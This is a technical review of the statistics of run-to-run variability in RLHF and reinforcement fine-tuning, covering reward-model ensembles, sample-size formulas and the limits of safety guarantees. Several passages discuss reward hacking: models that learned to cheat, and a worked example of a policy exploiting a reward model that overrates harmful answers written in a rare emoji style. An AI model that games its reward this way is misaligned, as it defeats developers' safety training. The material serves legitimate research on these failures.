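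Part of the low score may come from formatting. In that run, 41% of answers lacked the final line specified in the prompt, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. The rest of the variation seems to reflect the model switching between two habits more than a general loss of ability. In one comparison, the model recognized 84.7% of true statements as true with one seed but only 17.3% with another. It had started to call them unknown, while its answers to the other statements hardly changed.

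### Does the contrast hold?

Kirouane and Petrocheilos's result fits better with the rule that runs differ less in traits that training determines more firmly. It contradicts the simpler rule that accuracy is stable and other traits are not. Every reasoning example in their data was in Greek, so all three runs learned to reason in Greek. The examples gave much less firm guidance on when the model should answer "true" and when it should answer "unknown". Fraser and colleagues' data contained no guidance about refusing unsafe requests, and in Feng and colleagues' puzzles the reward was 0 for every failure, whether or not the model admitted it.

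This rule is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The studies measure traits on different scales, so we can't directly compare a standard deviation of 0.091 in the dependence gap with one of 0.5 points in problems solved. Traits near 0% or 100%, such as reasoning in Greek and the cheating in Jose and Stastny's runs, also have little room to vary. A fairer comparison would measure a rewarded trait and an unrewarded one in the same runs, using traits whose rates are near the middle of the percentage scale, and subtract the noise of each test. Feng and colleagues' puzzles come closest to this.

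Selection may exaggerate the contrast, because a researcher who measures 20 traits will notice the one that varies most, and papers are more likely to report a surprising swing than an uneventful repeat. Some traits outside the training tasks were also stable. In Yu and colleagues' runs, success on tasks with new data sources or targets varied by about one point, much like success on familiar tasks, but the new tasks still required the skill that the reward had trained.

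### Test noise and training noise

Part of any difference between two runs' scores is test noise, which can make results on short reasoning benchmarks change a lot from one test to the next. For a model that is right half the time, a 30-question mathematics test with one answer per question has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points.

Researchers can separate the two sources by testing one checkpoint several times and comparing the spread in its scores with the spread between runs. Raoof and colleagues tested their main checkpoint twice on every benchmark. The two scores differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks and by about 11 points on a set of 50 financial tasks. Raoof and colleagues conclude that most of the variation they saw on individual benchmarks came from the tests.

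If researchers train n models and test each one k times, the variance of the average score is

σ²(training)/n + σ²(test)/(nk)

where σ(training) is the standard deviation between runs and σ(test) is the standard deviation between tests of one model. Suppose these are 1 point and 2 points. One model tested ten times gives an average with a standard deviation of 1.18 points. Ten models tested once each give 0.71 points, even though the number of tests is the same. More testing of the first model could never bring its figure below 1 point, because it would still be only one run.

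A rough estimate of test noise can also show that a spread is suspiciously small. Yu and colleagues tested each model 250 times on the familiar tasks and 100 times on the others. If every task were equally hard, test noise alone would produce standard deviations of about 3 and 5 points, yet the spread between their runs was 1 point or less. The most likely explanation is that the models almost always succeeded on some tasks and almost always failed on others, so chance had little effect on their scores. The tests also used the same seeds for every model, which may have made the results more alike. There were only three runs per reward, so the small spread could also be partly luck.

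### Why the run is the unit of analysis

A p-value describes how surprising a result would be if only chance were at work, so it depends on which source of chance the researcher considers. Mendi and Bent's p-values for single runs account for chance in the choice of test conversations. A tiny p-value therefore shows that this model would probably have a similar gap on other conversations, but not that another model trained with the same reward would have one. Mendi and Bent argue that to compare rewards, researchers should treat each training run as one observation, no matter how many test questions the model answered.

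Jose and Stastny's paper contains a worked case. The error bars in their main comparison came from test samples pooled across runs, which, as they point out, can understate the variation between runs. In an appendix, they reduced each run to a single score and repeated the analysis. They compared the four runs that started from the document-trained model with the five that started from the ordinary one, using an exact permutation test:

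1. List the nine scores without saying which group each came from.
2. Count the ways to pick four of the nine. There are 126.
3. Calculate the difference between the two group averages for each choice.
4. Find the share of choices with a difference at least as large as the real one.

All four document-trained runs scored higher than all five others. Of the 126 ways to choose four of the nine runs, no other gave as large a difference, so the p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008, the smallest possible with this split. Leaving out one of the tests of bad behavior raised the p-value only to 0.016.

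The four runs appear to share a single document-trained model, so the test does not account for chance variation in the document training. It shows that this model leads to worse behavior after training on the flawed problems. To show that such documents generally have this effect, Jose and Stastny would have to repeat the document training with new seeds as well. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their study, where all runs started from one supervised checkpoint.

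With three runs in each group, a permutation test can't give a p-value below 0.1. Six runs can be assigned to the two groups in 20 ways, and swapping the groups always gives an equally large difference, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20. Yu and colleagues' second reward beat the first by 20.8 points, with no overlap between the seeds' scores, but a permutation test on those six runs would still give 0.1. A t-test gives a far smaller value because it also uses the size of the gap, but it assumes that scores are normally distributed, and three runs are too few to confirm that. The assumption is risky if training occasionally goes badly wrong, as it may have done in one of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three runs.

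### How many runs does a comparison need?

The answer depends on the difference a researcher wants to detect, measured against the spread between runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos use the standard formula for comparing two averages:

n = 2 × ((1.96 + z) × σ / Δ)²

Here n is the number of runs for each reward or recipe, σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference. The number 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The power is the chance of detecting a difference that exists, and it is set by z, which is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%.

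Detecting a difference of one standard deviation with 80% power takes 2 × 2.8², or about 16, runs for each reward. This formula assumes the standard deviation is known. With few runs, researchers have to estimate it from the same data, and a t-test then needs slightly more runs.

| True difference, in standard deviations | Runs per reward, by the formula | Runs per reward, with a t-test |
|---|---|---|
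| 0.5 | 63 | 64 |
| 1 | 16 | 17 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |

Most of these studies use three runs per reward, which can reliably detect only differences of about three standard deviations or more. That is enough when the standard deviation is one point and the effect is 20 points, but not for Mendi and Bent's comparison. If the true difference between their two rewards were the 0.056 they observed, and the standard deviation were the average of the two they measured, they would need about 23 runs per reward to detect the difference reliably.

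Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured a standard deviation of 4.4 points between seeds. They calculated that, for 90% power, they would need about 11 runs per recipe to confirm their largest effect, of 6.3 points, and about 40 to confirm one of 3.2 points. They could not do that many runs in either case. They withdrew five conclusions they had already written down, because a difference between seeds could explain them. One effect survived, a difference of 6.9 points between two kinds of recipe. It was smaller than the range between seeds, but it held across 15 separately trained models (p = 0.0008).

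The estimate of σ is uncertain. From three runs, the 95% confidence interval for Kirouane and Petrocheilos's standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. If the true value were at the upper end, a comparison would need about 40 times as many runs as their estimate suggests. A pilot with three seeds can therefore show that a recipe is unstable, but it is a poor basis for deciding how many more runs to do.

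The numbers of runs in the table are often impractical for large models. Sixteen runs for each of two rewards would take about 360,000 processor-hours if each run used as much computation as Zheng and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter runs. Smaller models need less computation, but their spread may differ, and in that study it was larger at 7 billion parameters than at 32 billion. Researchers can also save one run partway and continue it several times, as Feng and colleagues did. This takes less computation than starting over but misses any variation that arises before the save point. When none of this is feasible, a researcher can still report a single run accurately, as a finding about one model.

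### What a reproducible report should contain

Others can repeat a training run only if researchers publish the code, the data, all settings and the exact software versions. Raoof and colleagues, for example, list the specific revisions of the three code repositories they used, the hardware, the training settings and the limits on the model's working environment. They also released the trained checkpoint. Rounding differences can still make a repeated run diverge, so researchers should also state whether they repeated a run with the same seed and got the same result.

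A report on an RLHF run should include the reward model's weights, because the comparisons used to train that model are not enough to recreate it. For a verifiable reward, the report should include the grading program and its tests. If developers combine several rewards, the report should also give each reward's coefficient and any rescaling.

To show how much the outcome depends on chance, researchers should report:

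- every seed, and which random choices it controlled;
- the score of every run, including runs that collapsed or that the researchers stopped early;
- the rule for choosing a checkpoint, and whether they fixed it before seeing the test results;
- the number of tests per checkpoint, and the spread between them;
- which stages of training they repeated, and which checkpoint all the runs share.

Yu and colleagues report each seed's result, and they evaluated every final checkpoint without selecting the best. Mendi and Bent also report every seed's result, which reveals a change of sign that would have been hidden if they had reported only the average of +0.029.

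Error bars should be labeled with the source of variation they cover. An interval of ±1 point may describe repeated tests of one model, the choice of test questions or the spread between training runs, and one of these can be several times larger than another. The task score alone doesn't show how much honesty, refusals or reliance on reasoning vary between runs, so researchers who care about such traits have to measure them in every run. If they choose the main traits before training, they are less likely to single out whichever one varied most and wrongly attribute the variation to the reward.

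## Do reward-model ensembles and other remedies make the outcome stable?

Reward models that differ only in their random seeds often pick different answers, so developers sometimes train several and combine their scores into one reward. This reward-model ensemble might reduce over-optimization, in which the learned reward keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving. It might also make policies behave more alike when developers repeat the whole training process, but most experiments measure only over-optimization.

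### Rules for combining scores

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three rules for combining the reward models' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. The last two are conservative because they lower an answer's reward when the models disagree about it.

The rules can favor different answers. Suppose three reward models score three answers to one prompt, and λ is 0.5.

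| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 1.90 | 0.30 | 1.23 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| C | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

A ranks first by the mean, C by the minimum, and B by the variance penalty with λ = 0.5. If λ were 0.3, A would rank first by the variance penalty too. Developers who use an ensemble therefore also have to choose how to combine its scores, and different reasonable choices can change the result in a close case.

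The conservative rules also require the models' scores to be comparable. If model 3 gave every answer to this prompt 2 more points, its ranking would stay the same, but both conservative rules would now favor A. To guard against this, Eisenstein and colleagues trained the reward models with an extra loss term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

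combined reward = −β log(average of e^(−score/β))

For a very large β this is the mean, and as β approaches zero it becomes the minimum. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. At β = 1, this formula gives the three answers 1.22, 1.39 and 1.10, almost the same as the values in the last column of the table.

Hahami and colleagues suggest reusing the KL penalty's β here, which would leave no λ to tune. They recommend the variance version for small ensembles, but it can fail badly when β is low. At β = 0.1, the exact formula gives answer A a score of 0.41, while the variance version gives −4.8, far below any of A's three original scores. With five reward models, the variance estimate also has a typical error of about 71%. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test these choices in training.

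### What averaging can remove

Suppose each of m reward models makes an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, divided by m²:

(mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²) / m² = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/m

At ρ = 0.5, five models cut the error variance to 60% of a single model's, and ten cut it to 55%. No number of models can bring it below 50%. At ρ = 0.9, five models cut it only to 92%.

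Averaging can't remove the error that an ensemble's reward models share, but that error doesn't necessarily make retraining unpredictable. Suppose it comes entirely from the preference data. A second ensemble trained on the same data has the same shared error, so the two ensembles' average scores differ only because of their models' independent errors. If each ensemble has m models, whose errors have variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ, the variance of that difference is 2(1 − ρ)σ²/m, which shrinks toward zero as m grows. A large ensemble can therefore give nearly the same scores each time it is retrained and still be wrong. But if developers collect new labels or switch to another base model, some of the shared error changes, and a larger ensemble doesn't reduce that change.

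In an earlier example, one answer led another by 0.05, and retraining added independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each score. Two retrained reward models disagreed about which answer was better 46% of the time. Two five-member ensembles would disagree 34% of the time, and two 25-member ensembles 7% of the time. If the answers were tied, two ensembles of any size would disagree half the time.

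### Ensembles and over-optimization

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, instead of people, to label the comparisons and later judge the policies. To imitate human disagreement, they also made a version of the data with 25% of the labels reversed. They trained five much smaller reward models, with different seeds for the output layer and the data order, and used them to optimize a 1.4-billion-parameter policy.

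"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" first tested ensembles using best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 candidate answers. With reward models of 44 million parameters, the ensembles' final scores were about 30% higher than the average for single models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. With noisy labels, optimizing the mean of the reward models' scores still led to over-optimization. The two more conservative rules, which used the lowest score or subtracted a penalty for disagreement from the mean, didn't.

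In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced over-optimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty, with β = 0.01, eliminated it without noticeably lowering the final score. Eliminating it with a single reward model required β = 0.2, which lowered the score considerably. With noisy labels, the variance among the five models' scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on their mean, but only about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. This suggests that the policy trained on the mean was moving toward answers that some of the models overrated. Ensembles of four models usually worked about as well as ensembles of five.

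Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons instead and reached a less favorable conclusion. They built ensembles of five reward models. In some ensembles the members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and in others they also differed in their pretraining seeds. A larger reward model judged the results. The ensembles in the table average their members' scores, and the reinforcement learning runs use β = 0.01. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the selected answer beat one from the starting model.

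| Test | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best of 64, 3-billion-parameter reward models | 85.3% wins | 87.3% wins | 90.0% wins |
| Assistant, best of 32, 3 billion | 77.9% wins | 80.5% wins | 81.6% wins |
| Summaries, reinforcement learning, 3 billion | score 1.73 | score 2.36 | score 2.37 |
| Summaries, reinforcement learning, 770 million | score 1.43 | score 1.56 | score 2.04 |
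| Summaries, reinforcement learning, 220 million | score −1.78 | score −1.31 | score −0.82 |

The ensembles helped in every row, but they didn't prevent over-optimization with the smallest reward models. With those models, the ensemble with different pretraining seeds did better at β = 0.1, scoring −0.37. The choice of rule for combining rewards mattered little, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

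These scores may be too favorable, because the judge was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a separate language model, PaLM 2, as the judge, they found more over-optimization.

### Errors that all members share

Reward models vary more when they have different pretraining seeds than when they differ only in their fine-tuning seeds, because fine-tuning mostly adjusts how a model uses features it already has. Two 3-billion-parameter reward models for summaries with the same pretraining seed agreed on which of two summaries was better 86% of the time, which implies a correlation of about 0.90 between their scores. With different pretraining seeds, the correlation is 0.77. So about 10% of the variance in a model's scores is specific to that model when the pretraining seed is shared, and 23% when it is not. Averaging can reduce only this model-specific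 part. Getting the extra variety takes a lot of compute, because developers have to pretrain every member of the ensemble from scratch.

The members of even these ensembles shared some errors. The assistant trained on the ensemble's mean reward used lists in roughly half its answers, as did the policies trained on three of the ensemble's five members. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. When Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded summaries for consistency with the source text, the summaries became short and left out numbers, whether the reward came from the ensemble or from any one of its members.

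Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data. Reinforcement learning can move a policy toward answers on which all the reward models make the same mistake. Their scores then agree, so a penalty for disagreement has almost no effect.

The list result also shows why stability and quality are different aims. If most reward models trained on these data favor lists, a large ensemble will favor them almost every time. Retrained assistants would then be more alike than those trained on single reward models, but they would consistently overuse lists.

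### Combining the models more cheaply

An ensemble normally has to run every member on every answer. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the reward models' weights into a single model, which takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals. The reward models must be fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, so that their weights stay close enough together for a model partway between two of them to still work. Averaging models pretrained with different seeds would generally fail, so this method can't use that more effective kind of variety.

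Ramé and colleagues tested weight averaging on summaries, with a large language model providing the preferences. By those preferences, a policy trained on the average of six reward models beat one trained on the best single reward model 79.4% of the time. Averaging ten reward models delayed over-optimization but didn't raise the best score. Weight averaging also did better than score averaging, but the researchers compared the two for only two reward models because larger ensembles took too much computation.

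Ramé and colleagues show in a simplified mathematical model that weight averaging favors features that most runs learn. If a run learns a feature with probability p, averaging the models' scores scales that feature by p, while averaging their weights scales it by p². A feature learned in 90% of runs then counts about 20 times as much as one learned in 20%, instead of 4.5 times. Consistent with this, when the researchers reversed 25% of the labels, the weight-averaged model memorized fewer of the wrong ones. Weight averaging should also make retrained reward models more alike, since features that only some runs learn count for less, but the experiments tested quality, not similarity. A bias that every run learns, such as a preference for long summaries, remains. Weight averaging also leaves no separate scores to compare for disagreement.

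Another way to save computation is to give one network several output layers. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a reward model with three output layers led to about the same policy performance as three full reward models. It needed one epoch of reward-model training instead of three. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) uses a single reward model that predicts a distribution of rewards, and subtracts a penalty when the distribution suggests uncertainty. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), ensembles are still the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty.

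### Do repeated runs become more alike?

Banerjee and colleagues measured the spread between repeated policy runs more thoroughly than the other ensemble studies. For each of seven combinations of language model and reward source, they trained 80 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with a variance-aware version, which multiplies the KL penalty for each answer by the variance of its reward. This keeps the policy closer to the reference model where the reward is uncertain.

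In one of the seven combinations tested, GPT-2, a small language model, was trained on the mean of ten reward models, and a larger reward model served as the true reward. The variance of the true reward across runs fell from 0.076 to 0.012, while the average barely changed. The share of policies that ended up worse than the starting model fell from 29% to 5%. Across all seven combinations, the variance fell by a factor of 2.5 to 9. The share of worse policies also fell in every combination, but in one case only from 48% to 41%.

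A stronger penalty may explain much of this. The ordinary version gave the penalty a weight of 1, while the other used the variance as the weight, which had a median above 3.8 on each set of benchmark answers that Banerjee and colleagues examined. The penalty on GPT-2 may therefore have been several times as strong. Their main comparison doesn't include ordinary training with an equally strong but uniform penalty, so we can't tell how much the information about uncertainty helped.

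The 80 runs also shared one ensemble, whose ten members were output layers on a single frozen network. The results therefore show how much policy training varies, but not how retraining the reward models would change the outcome. They also cover only average reward, and policies with equal rewards can still differ in honesty or style. In the other six combinations, a prompted language model gave a range of scores for how pleasing a text was, and training used a random score from that range. This tests whether training tolerates noise more than whether it can handle disagreement between reward models.

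For relearned rewards, the closest evidence is still McKinney and colleagues' grid world, where averaging five reward networks prevented the severe failures.

### A larger penalty or a more complete reward

Raising β limits how far any reward change can move the best policy, but it also limits how much the policy can improve. With Eisenstein and colleagues' largest ensemble of pretraining seeds, the summary policy scored 2.37 at β = 0.01, 0.96 at β = 0.1 and −0.31 at β = 0.3. For a reward change of 0.1, the upper limits on the total variation distance between the old and new best policies at these settings are nearly 1, 0.46 and 0.17. In this case, raising β enough to guarantee stability would have removed most of the benefit of training.

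Developers can instead reward a trait that they would otherwise leave to chance. Even a small bonus can break a tie, but the result is robust to retraining only if the bonus is large compared with the noise in the scores. In the example with a reward gap of 0.05 and noise of 0.1, a reliable bonus of 0.2 for the better answer raises the gap to 0.25. Two retrained reward models would then disagree 7% of the time instead of 46%. Averaging 25 reward models has the same effect, because it also makes the gap five times as large relative to the noise.

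Mendi and Bent's few runs fit this reasoning, since the dependence gap varied less between seeds when the reward included a related bonus. But developers have to anticipate the trait, because traits they don't reward can still vary between runs, and they have to grade it reliably, because a consistent grading mistake becomes a new bias. The bonus may also lower accuracy if the trait conflicts with being accurate.

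### Rewards that preserve several good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a correction called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). Instead of preserving the reference model's preferences among equally rewarded answers, as the KL penalty does, MARA aims to make all good answers equally likely. It takes a good answer that the reference model gives often as an anchor, and sets the reward of every other good answer y to

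anchor's reward + β log(π_ref(anchor)/π_ref(y))

If the reference model produces the anchor ten times as often as y and β is 0.1, y receives 0.23 more reward than the anchor, which exactly offsets y's lower starting probability. GX-Chen and colleagues report more varied answers with no loss of quality, in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

This correction would also remove one source of instability. The scores of two good answers no longer affect their relative probabilities, so a change from 0.799 to 0.801 makes no difference. With a learned reward, however, developers have to choose the score above which an answer counts as good, and a small change in score can still cause a large change in the policy at that threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.7, the anchor scores 0.8, β is 0.01 and the reference model gives two answers equally often. If the second answer scores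 0.699, the best policy gives it about 0.004% of the time. If it scores 0.701, the best policy gives it half the time. Verifiable rewards avoid this problem because they are either 0 or 1, unless the grader makes a mistake.

Sinha and colleagues' method divides each reward by the outcome's frequency. In theory, this makes each outcome's final probability proportional to its reward, with no threshold at which a small change in reward has a large effect. Two answers scored 0.800 and 0.799 would have shares of 50.03% and 49.97%, and raising the second score to 0.801 would just reverse these shares.

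This stability lowers quality, since an answer with half the best reward would still be half as likely as the best one. The result also depends on where the reward scale starts. Adding 10 to every score would make good and bad answers almost equally likely, so the method suits a verifiable reward better than a reward model, whose zero point is arbitrary. The method also requires a way to tell when two texts count as the same outcome, which is easy for a puzzle but not for an essay. In a two-dimensional grid task, it ended about nine times closer to the target distribution than GRPO did, but in four dimensions it reduced the distance by only 29%.

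### Averaging policies or choosing one

Developers could also combine the policies from several runs, for instance by answering each prompt with a randomly chosen one. If the rate of some trait has a standard deviation of σ between independent runs, the average over k policies has a standard deviation of σ/√k, so combining four policies halves the spread. But the average may not be desirable. If two of the four policies always admit failures and the other two never do, the combination admits them half the time.

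This approach requires training k policies and keeping them all available. Averaging the policies' weights would leave only one model to run, and policies fine-tuned from the same reference model may be similar enough for this to work. But the averaged model wouldn't necessarily behave like the average of the original policies. Ramé and colleagues' results are about the accuracy of reward models, so they don't show whether averaging weights would stabilize a policy's honesty or style.

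Choosing the best of several runs is simpler to do. If a trait varies normally between runs and developers can measure it precisely, the best of five runs will on average be 1.16 standard deviations better than a typical run. The selected run also varies less if the whole procedure is repeated, with a standard deviation 0.67 times that of single runs. Averaging five policies would reduce the standard deviation further, to 0.45 times that of single runs, but wouldn't improve the trait on average.

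Selecting among training runs affects only the traits that developers measure and those correlated with them. If honesty is unrelated to accuracy and developers choose the most accurate run, the selected model's honesty varies as much as that of a single run. The number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of traits. If half of all runs are acceptable on each of five independent traits, only about 3% are acceptable on all five, so developers would need about 32 runs on average to find one.

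## What can be guaranteed about the safety of a model that retraining might change?

Suppose a developer tests a finished model on 3,000 harmful requests and it refuses them all. The developer can say with 95% confidence that this checkpoint complies with fewer than one in 1,000 requests of that kind. The developer learns much less about the next checkpoint trained with the same recipe, because all 3,000 answers came from one training run and so are only a single observation of the recipe.

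Differences between training runs can't undermine a claim about a particular checkpoint, because its weights are fixed. But a claim about a training procedure, such as "training with this reward produces models that refuse harmful requests", also covers future runs, so developers have to support it by repeating the training or proving something about it.

### The limits of a checkpoint claim

Even a safety claim about a single checkpoint holds only for the settings and kinds of request that were tested. For example, Fraser and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models at temperatures of zero and 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. The Llama models fulfilled more unsafe requests on average at the higher temperature, but the Mistral models showed no clear difference.

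Further fine-tuning creates a new checkpoint, even if a customer uses harmless data. Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning made their models more harmful, but the increase was much smaller when they trained Llama-3.2-1B on its own answers to the same questions. A safety result may therefore be more likely to still apply when the new data resemble what the model already writes, though the evidence comes from one small model. Results also generally varied more across repeated tests of a single fine-tuned model than across repeated tests of the original, so an error margin estimated before an update may be too narrow afterwards.

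### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose a procedure produces a bad model with probability p, independently in each run. The chance that n runs are all good is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate of bad runs that n clean runs leave open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean runs, with no bad ones | Rate of bad runs still possible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
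| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

The 45% for five clean runs is an upper limit, not an estimate. If every value of p seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that the sixth run is bad would be one in seven. But to claim that the procedure fails less than 5% of the time, a developer needs 59 clean runs, or 93 runs in total if one of them is bad. At the scale of Zheng and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter runs, 59 runs would take about 665,000 processor-hours.

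The calculation also holds only if the tests detect every bad model. If they detect only 80%, five clean results do not rule out a bad-model rate of 56%.

The training runs must repeat everything the claim covers. If a developer trains 59 policies on one reward model, the results can put an upper bound on how often policy training goes wrong with that reward model. The 59 results count as only one observation for a claim that also covers retraining the reward model.

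Developers need fewer runs if they measure a trait on a scale and assume it is normally distributed across runs. Suppose the models from five runs admit failure 60% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. By the standard formula for tolerance limits, the developer can be 95% confident that at least 95% of future runs will stay above 60 − 4.2 × 5, or 39%. The assumption of normality is doubtful when runs fall into distinct groups, as with Jose and Stastny's models, which cheated nearly all the time once they had learned to cheat. A rare second group may not appear in five runs.

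### An accurate reward model with a harmful best policy

Since repeated runs are so expensive, developers might hope to prove that a procedure is safe from the accuracy of its reward model. Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, examine when such a proof is possible. They call a data distribution safe if two conditions always guarantee a third:

1. The reward model's average error on that distribution is below a chosen limit, ε.
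2. The policy is optimal for the reward model, with or without a penalty such as the KL penalty.
3. The policy's regret under the true reward is then below a chosen limit, L.

Regret is the reward a policy loses compared with the best policy, scaled here so that the best policy has regret 0 and the worst has regret 1. Unlike in the earlier bounds, ε is an average error, so a few scores can be badly wrong even when ε is small. The paper uses the term "error-regret mismatch" for cases where a reward model has low average error but the policy that is optimal under that model has high regret.

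In one example, developers train a chatbot to refuse to answer questions such as how to build a bomb. The chatbot could give a harmful answer in many styles, including one that replaces every space with a cat emoji, and at least one of these styles will be very rare in the training data.

Suppose a refusal has a true reward of 1 and any harmful answer has 0. In the training data for one prompt, 60% of answers are refusals, 39.99% are harmful answers in ordinary styles and 0.01% are harmful answers in the emoji style. A reward model scores everything correctly except answers in the emoji style, which it scores 2. Its average error is 0.0001 × 2, or 0.0002. A test of 1,000 comparisons from the same source has an 82% chance of including no emoji answer. But without a penalty, the best policy for this reward model always gives a harmful answer in the emoji style, and its regret is 1.

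Fluri and colleagues first prove an encouraging result. If the data give every possible action some probability, there is always an average error small enough to make the distribution safe. But the required error depends on the probability of the rarest action. For a single prompt with rewards between 0 and 1, a sufficient condition is

ε < L × (probability of the rarest answer)

because a policy with regret L can look best only if the reward model's errors on two answers add up to at least L. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible answers of ten tokens, so the rarest can't have a probability above 10⁻⁵⁰. No one could train a reward model to that accuracy or test whether they had.

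The main negative result instead fixes the error bound ε and the regret threshold L first. The data are then unsafe whenever some policy has a regret of at least L and its behavior is rare enough in the data. In some cases no data distribution is safe. For example, with 101 non-overlapping harmful styles, at least one must make up less than 1% of any dataset, so a reward model can overrate that style while keeping its average error within 0.01. Collecting more examples of one style shrinks the others' share of the data, so it doesn't make the data safe unless the developers also reduce the error.

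For training without regularization, Fluri and colleagues also give a set of linear inequalities that specifies exactly which distributions are safe. Developers can't use them as a test, because the inequalities depend on the true reward.

These are worst-case results. A distribution counts as unsafe if even one bad reward model meets the accuracy limit, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Fluri and colleagues leave open how many failures in practice have this cause, and call their results weak evidence that current methods are too immature for high-stakes use. The theorems rule out a safety guarantee based only on the reward model's average accuracy, but they don't show that a retrained model will probably be harmful. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, average accuracy hardly varied between seeds, even though the models often picked different answers.

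### What regularization changes

A KL penalty makes it harder for a policy to exploit a rare answer. Suppose that in the chatbot example, the reference model gives the same mix of answers as the training data. The tilting formula then gives these shares for the best policy.

| Penalty weight β | Refusals | Ordinary harmful answers | Harmful answers in emoji style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.3% | 19.7% | 0.04% |
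| 0.2 | 97.2% | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| 0.1 | 21.4% | under 0.001% | 78.6% |
| No penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At β = 1, the penalty suppresses the emoji style but also keeps many of the reference model's ordinary harmful answers. At β = 0.1, those answers disappear, but the emoji style takes over. An intermediate weight works fairly well, but a developer who didn't know about the error couldn't calculate it.

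Fluri and colleagues prove that the KL penalty doesn't remove the problem in general. If the reference model gives bad answers a low enough probability on every prompt, a reward model can predict people's choices accurately and still lead to a penalized policy with high regret. This is possible because making an answer ten times rarer lets a reward model overrate it ten times as much without increasing its average error, but raises the reward needed to overcome the penalty by only 2.3β. Fluri and colleagues expect bad answers to be rare enough in practice, since language models give most possible answers a tiny probability.

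Tang and colleagues provide a guarantee for policies that stay close to the reward model's training data:

|average learned reward − average true reward| ≤ C × √(mean squared error)

The error is the reward model's error on its training data. C measures how far the policy has moved from those data. It is calculated by dividing each answer's probability under the policy by its probability in the data, squaring the ratio, averaging over the data and taking the square root. C is 1 if the policy's probabilities match those in the data. If the policy gives only answers that made up 1% of the data, in their original proportions, C is 10.

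In the chatbot example, the square root of the mean squared error is 0.02. At β = 0.2, C is 2.7 and the limit is 0.054, close to the 0.048 by which the reward model actually overrates the policy. At β = 0.1, C rises to 79 and the limit to 1.57, almost exactly the actual amount. Developers could therefore use the limit to tell a mild case from a severe one if they knew both C and the error. They can estimate C from the trained policy's own answers, but they usually can't observe the error, because people's comparisons don't reveal the true reward.

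C also grows quickly as training continues. If the reward model was trained on the reference model's answers to the same prompts, C is at least e^(KL/2), which is about 148 for a KL divergence of 10. Keeping the bound below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 would then require a root mean squared error below 0.0007. The bound covers only average reward, so a policy can satisfy it and still occasionally give a very harmful answer.

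### When is the stability bound informative?

The bounds by Fluri and by Tang and colleagues compare a learned reward with the true one. The earlier limit of tanh(ε/(2β)) compares the best policies for two versions of a learned reward, where ε is again the largest change in any score. It guarantees that every kind of answer stays within 5 percentage points of its old share only if ε is at most about a tenth of β, or 0.01 when β = 0.1.

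Eisenstein and colleagues' largest summary models suggest how much scores change in practice. One such model scored its pick out of 64 summaries 2.21 points above the average summary. The best of 64 draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, so the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.94. With a correlation of 0.77 between models with different pretraining seeds, the typical difference between two models' scores for the same summary is

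0.94 × √(2 × (1 − 0.77)) ≈ 0.64

The largest difference over all possible summaries must be greater than 0.64, but even a difference of 0.64 makes the limit 0.997 at β = 0.1 and 0.79 at β = 0.3. Guaranteeing a change of at most 5 points would require a β of at least 6.4. In the same study, a β of 0.3 already removed most of the benefit of training. If the differences came only from independent errors, each ensemble would have to average about 4,100 reward models to reduce the typical difference to 0.01.

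So the bound is informative for small edits, such as correcting a few labels when each correction changes the scores slightly, but not for a full retraining of these reward models. It also applies only to the best policy, which training may not reach.

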